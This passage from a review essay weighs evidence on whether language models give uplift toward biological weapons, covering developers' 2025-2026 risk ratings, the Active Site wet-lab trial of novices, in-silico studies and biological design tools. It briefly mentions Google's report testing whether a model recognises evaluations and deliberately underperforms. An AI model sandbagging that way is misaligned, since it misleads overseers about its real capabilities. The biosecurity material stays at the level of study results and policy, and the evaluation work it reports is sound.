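In 2025 both companies said they could no longer be confident that the danger was absent, though neither announced having observed it. Peppin and colleagues could accept this and keep their conclusion, because "we can't rule it out" and "there is no good evidence for it" are compatible. But they lost the developers' support. Their paper had quoted OpenAI's assurances about o1-preview, and anyone who counted those assurances as evidence in 2024 should give some weight to their withdrawal in 2025.

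Ho and Berg point out that AI companies have a commercial reason to under-report dangerous capabilities or to test for them half-heartedly, because a bad result brings extra work and delay. On that view, an admission of possible danger is more credible than a denial. A warning about a model's power could also be good advertising, but the safeguards turn away paying customers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because it passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model.

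### Ratings at the end of 2026

OpenAI has kept its risk categories. In July 2026 it treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November, but rated them Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI is evidently willing to use the top category, so its decision not to use it for biology is somewhat informative.

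OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability. The Critical level concerns help for experts, and some of the newer tests resemble research more than an exam. Turner (2026) quotes several of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one exploratory test, the model had to predict which hypotheses would hold up in 21 experiments that academics had run but not yet published. In another, it had to carry out weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Two pandemic scientists also tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, and judged it weak at combining known concepts creatively.

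Anthropic has changed its categories more. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could stand in for expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, with novel weapons as the main worry. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold for novel weapons.

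In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty. The November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, did not trigger CB-2 either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have triggered it. Ho and Berg had made much the same complaint about Claude Opus 4.

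MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that under the new scheme Anthropic concentrates on whether its models can replace or accelerate experts, because it already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic training. MCNAIR wants new tests for this, more trials with people, and independent risk assessments. The paper by Peppin and colleagues was mostly about whether language models help beginners, and Anthropic largely treated that question as settled, as a precaution, before anyone had answered it by experiment.

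Anthropic's own wording suggests that whether AI can help non-experts develop biological weapons remains an open question. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5's uplift for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons as limited, though uncertain. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the stronger Claude Mythos 5 to develop them.

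Google's system is based on Critical Capability Levels, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse against these levels. It also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them, which matters because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well.

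### How much of this contradicts the paper

Critics of the paper argue that the kinds of evidence that were reassuring in 2024 should now be worrying, because the results have changed. In 2024, sceptics could say that models lacked practical laboratory knowledge, that controlled comparisons showed little or no gain, and that the developers themselves saw limited risk. By the middle of 2025, models were beating virologists at troubleshooting, a controlled comparison had shown a large gain in planning, and two leading developers had withdrawn their assurances.

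The point about consistency is fair, but the paper's defenders have a good answer to the rest. Peppin and colleagues argued that a model's performance on biology knowledge tests is weak evidence about the whole biorisk chain, and they did not rest their case on low scores. Every result described above comes from text, images or simulation, and a person can read perfect advice and still contaminate the sample. Ho and Berg call the skill that people gain only through hands-on work somatic tacit knowledge, and they agree that multiple-choice tests and written planning trials don't capture it. The tests also don't show whether someone could get into a well-equipped virology laboratory or build one unnoticed.

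Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate two barriers, manual skill and access to laboratories. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. Some tacit knowledge also isn't manual, such as knowing what a failed experiment probably means, and the VCT is decent evidence that models have a good deal of this kind. "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" therefore looks wrong, or at least too confident, in treating tacit knowledge as one barrier, because a language model could always have acquired part of it.

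Actual misuse is more direct evidence, and there is a little of it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This makes it harder to treat malicious or reckless use as hypothetical, but it doesn't show that Claude gave the scientists anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. The case also involved scientists, whereas most of the 2025 safeguards were designed to stop novices.

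Ho and Berg conclude that the companies' tests "do not provide strong evidence" that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they also judge that Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3. These judgements are compatible because the tests were too weak to either establish the danger or rule it out, and for a harm this large, failing to rule it out is enough to justify moderate safeguards. Peppin and colleagues were right that the danger had not been established, but they said much less about whether it had been ruled out.

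The review also found large gaps in what companies reported about their testing. Anthropic reported the most, followed by OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta gave less detail than either. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological tests on their models, although xAI had mentioned considering some. Staff from Mistral and one other AI company had co-written "The Reality of AI and Biorisk", which called for better experiments.

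Ho and Berg concluded that researchers would probably have to run laboratory trials with people to answer the sceptics properly. They expected even those trials to be hard to interpret. A trial could exaggerate the danger by setting too simple a task or supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could understate the danger because volunteers have less time than a determined attacker and much less reason to persist.

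## Whether AI helps people do the work: trials since 2025 and biological design tools

Ho and Berg wanted laboratory trials with people, and at least two have since appeared, both with novices. The larger, run by the non-profit Active Site, is the best evidence so far on whether a language model helps beginners do laboratory biology. Its main result supports Peppin and colleagues more than most forecasters had expected.

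### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. From June to August 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

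The five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Participants received safety training, a short statement of each goal, and a stock list that included things they didn't need, but nobody taught them how to do the work. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used an LLM. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were much less of a problem than in RAND's 2024 study.

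Active Site preregistered its main measure, the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

There were only nine successes, so one more with an LLM and one fewer without would have reversed the result to five to four in favor of the LLM group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

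### What an estimate of 1.42 means

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that novices with LLMs would succeed 1.42 times as often as those without on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If 20 out of 100 novices can do a task with only the internet, the central estimate is that about 28 could do it with an LLM, and the interval runs from about 15 to about 52. The trial is therefore compatible with LLMs giving no help (20) or doubling success (40). Under the statistical model, the probability that LLMs help at least a little is 85.5%.

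The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, even though the raw count slightly favoured the internet group, because it also uses results from the tasks where people with LLMs did better. This is reasonable with sparse data, but Active Site added the analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison. Its most useful result may be the upper limit, which makes a fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models look unlikely for people like these participants.

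### Did LLMs help with cell culture?

Some summaries of the trial report a significant gain in growing cells, but the paper's abstract reports no significant difference on any individual task.

Both have a basis in the paper, which analyses two sets of people. Among everyone randomly assigned to a group, 53 of 77 succeeded with LLMs and 42 of 76 without (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), a difference that narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with LLMs and 40 of 64 without (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), which is statistically significant.

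The first comparison is more reliable. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but participants then chose whether to keep coming, and having an LLM might have affected that choice. The abstract is therefore right, though a difference of 13 percentage points is not negligible. People with LLMs also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, a difference that was significant in the full group.

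Other results also suggested modest help. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. Peppin and colleagues had found no study linking better information from an LLM to success later in the biorisk chain. There is now weak evidence of such a link.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1.

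Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished, and a final chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without. Staff helped participants who were stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the model contributed.

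Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured uplift, and their observations are more interesting than the counts. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but some users said its long answers slowed the work down.

### Much larger gains on a computer

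The results are very different for tasks that involve no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The interval is for an odds ratio, which is larger here than the ratio of the two accuracy rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The odds of a correct answer rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5, or nearly four times.

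This is still a big effect. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs, which is above the expert average, and 5.1% without. But the internet-only group's low score was partly due to the test's design, because SecureBio had removed questions that a search engine could answer. The ratio would probably be smaller on unfiltered questions. The short-answer tests also had only ten participants, though each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without LLMs.

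LLMs gave no advantage on a long virology design problem. The internet-only group averaged 0.582 and the LLM group 0.534, scores that Zhang and colleagues treat as statistically similar. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so much of the searching was already done. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test. Still, the result suggests that some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, the kind of help Peppin and colleagues thought mattered least.

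On many of the tests, the best LLM working alone beat the novices using LLMs, so the novices evidently weren't getting all the help the models could give. Zhang and colleagues leave open what would happen in a wet lab.

### Whether the novices lacked skill or good advice

The obvious explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes skills that text can't convey. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn delicate procedures through hands-on mentorship, which builds muscle memory and sense memory. Active Site's participants gave this some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and people with LLMs became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Professionals seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google,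 Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

Another, more mundane explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans presented a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. It focused on the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, a puzzle that people could solve entirely on a computer.

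Active Site had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, of which only some were correct, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 were using the right pieces, and only 29 of those had also chosen a method that could work. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29. The original records implied a success rate at the bench of only 21%, which made failures in hands-on work look more common than they were.

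Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task and 17 failed. If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who had a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. Bad advice and lack of skill both seem to have mattered, and bad advice should become less of a problem as models improve.

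Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think future trials could find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but they tested the models' advice itself, and nobody has yet repeated the trial with people following that advice.

### How hard the skills are to learn

Another group at SecureBio doubts that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that “tacit knowledge” covers everything from using a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has described before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably and years to troubleshoot new kinds of failure. They accept that expert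 judgement is a barrier, but think that people who want to cause harm may not always need it.

They argue that the basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences awarded in the US in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual engineering biology competition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of those people had teachers. The Active Site trial provides better evidence, because more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow human cells, a skill thought to be difficult to learn without a mentor.

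But the same trial shows that a few basic skills are far from enough to complete the work. About 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to work in secret. Jia and colleagues are persuasive about individual techniques, but Olvera's side is more persuasive about the whole sequence, in which a person has to get many steps right in a row.

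### How the result changed people's estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 27% success with LLMs and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

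Learning the trial's result changed respondents' views on risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which may partly explain the small change, because a trial of novices provides little evidence about accidents in professional laboratories.

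Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore considered such trials relevant to the risk, but a fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled their risk estimate. For an actual repeat in 2026, their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% success.

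Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, interprets the result similarly in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He thinks it shows that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but he warns against judging risk from it alone, because the trial covers one kind of threat and real users might get more out of the models than its participants did. For instance, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

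It is difficult to say whether this trial was easier or harder than the real work, as Ho and Berg had expected of such trials. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. But they couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

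The models tested are also old by now. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and several generations have followed. On the present schedule, any trial will describe models that most users have already stopped using. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. METR puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, with four people working on it for over a year.

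### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some biosecurity writers think focusing on beginners is a mistake. People who already know some biology can ask better questions, notice wrong answers and carry out more of what the model suggests. They should benefit from a new model sooner than beginners, so by the time trials find a large effect on beginners, the danger from people with training may have been growing for a while. Past attackers were also more like trained people than beginners. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme included people with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an army biodefence researcher.

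The reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million would attempt a mass-casualty attack given the ability, a country of 100 million people that includes 100,000 trained biologists would have about 100 untrained would-be attackers and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. The trained group would be the greater danger only if each member was more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but then a tool that raised it slightly would matter a good deal.

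*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on what people already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to work across disciplines. These experts seem especially worth testing because they have the manual skills that Active Site's novices lacked, but may not have the knowledge that models can supply.

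Anthropic has tested people with doctorates, but only on written work. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as experts with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people, those with the model averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans had enough problems that Anthropic judged none fully viable.

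The second ratio is 1.73. The two ratios don't show whether the newer model helped more or less, because the tasks differed and a ratio also depends on how well people do without help. If the maximum score is 1, a group that starts at 0.37 can't improve by more than 2.7 times. The two trials do show that current models improve experts' plans as well as beginners' answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts had gained less than one point out of ten.

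Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which experts do laboratory work with and without an LLM. METR calls for one, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. This gap is a problem for the paper's defenders too, because a trial of undergraduates provides little evidence about the states and sophisticated users whom Peppin and colleagues saw as the main risk from design tools.

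### Biological design tools since the paper

The paper's other claim, that biological design tools pose no immediate risk, has been tested much less. No published trial seems to compare people with and without such a tool, so the newer evidence is mostly about what the tools can do.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models trained on genomes to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. This result goes well beyond the examples given by Peppin and colleagues, who had described tools that often performed poorly even at the tasks they were built for.

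Much of the argument in "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" still holds. About 95% of the designs failed. The team were experts who started from a well-studied natural virus and had to build and test the candidates in a laboratory. The developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, which fits the paper's point that a tool is less useful for designing things it has no data about. However, another developer could choose to include that data.

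RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an index of these tools the same year. They rated 13 of 57 leading tools as having high potential for misuse, and eight of the 13 were fully open source. The ratings are expert judgments of what a tool might contribute, and they don't show that anyone could turn its output into a weapon.

The need for skilled users may be the part of the paper's case least likely to last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes "agentic scaffolding", software that lets a language model plan, run other tools and act on the results. It says this can make a system more capable than the model alone. With such a system, a person would need less expertise to operate a design tool, but would still have to make and test whatever it designed.
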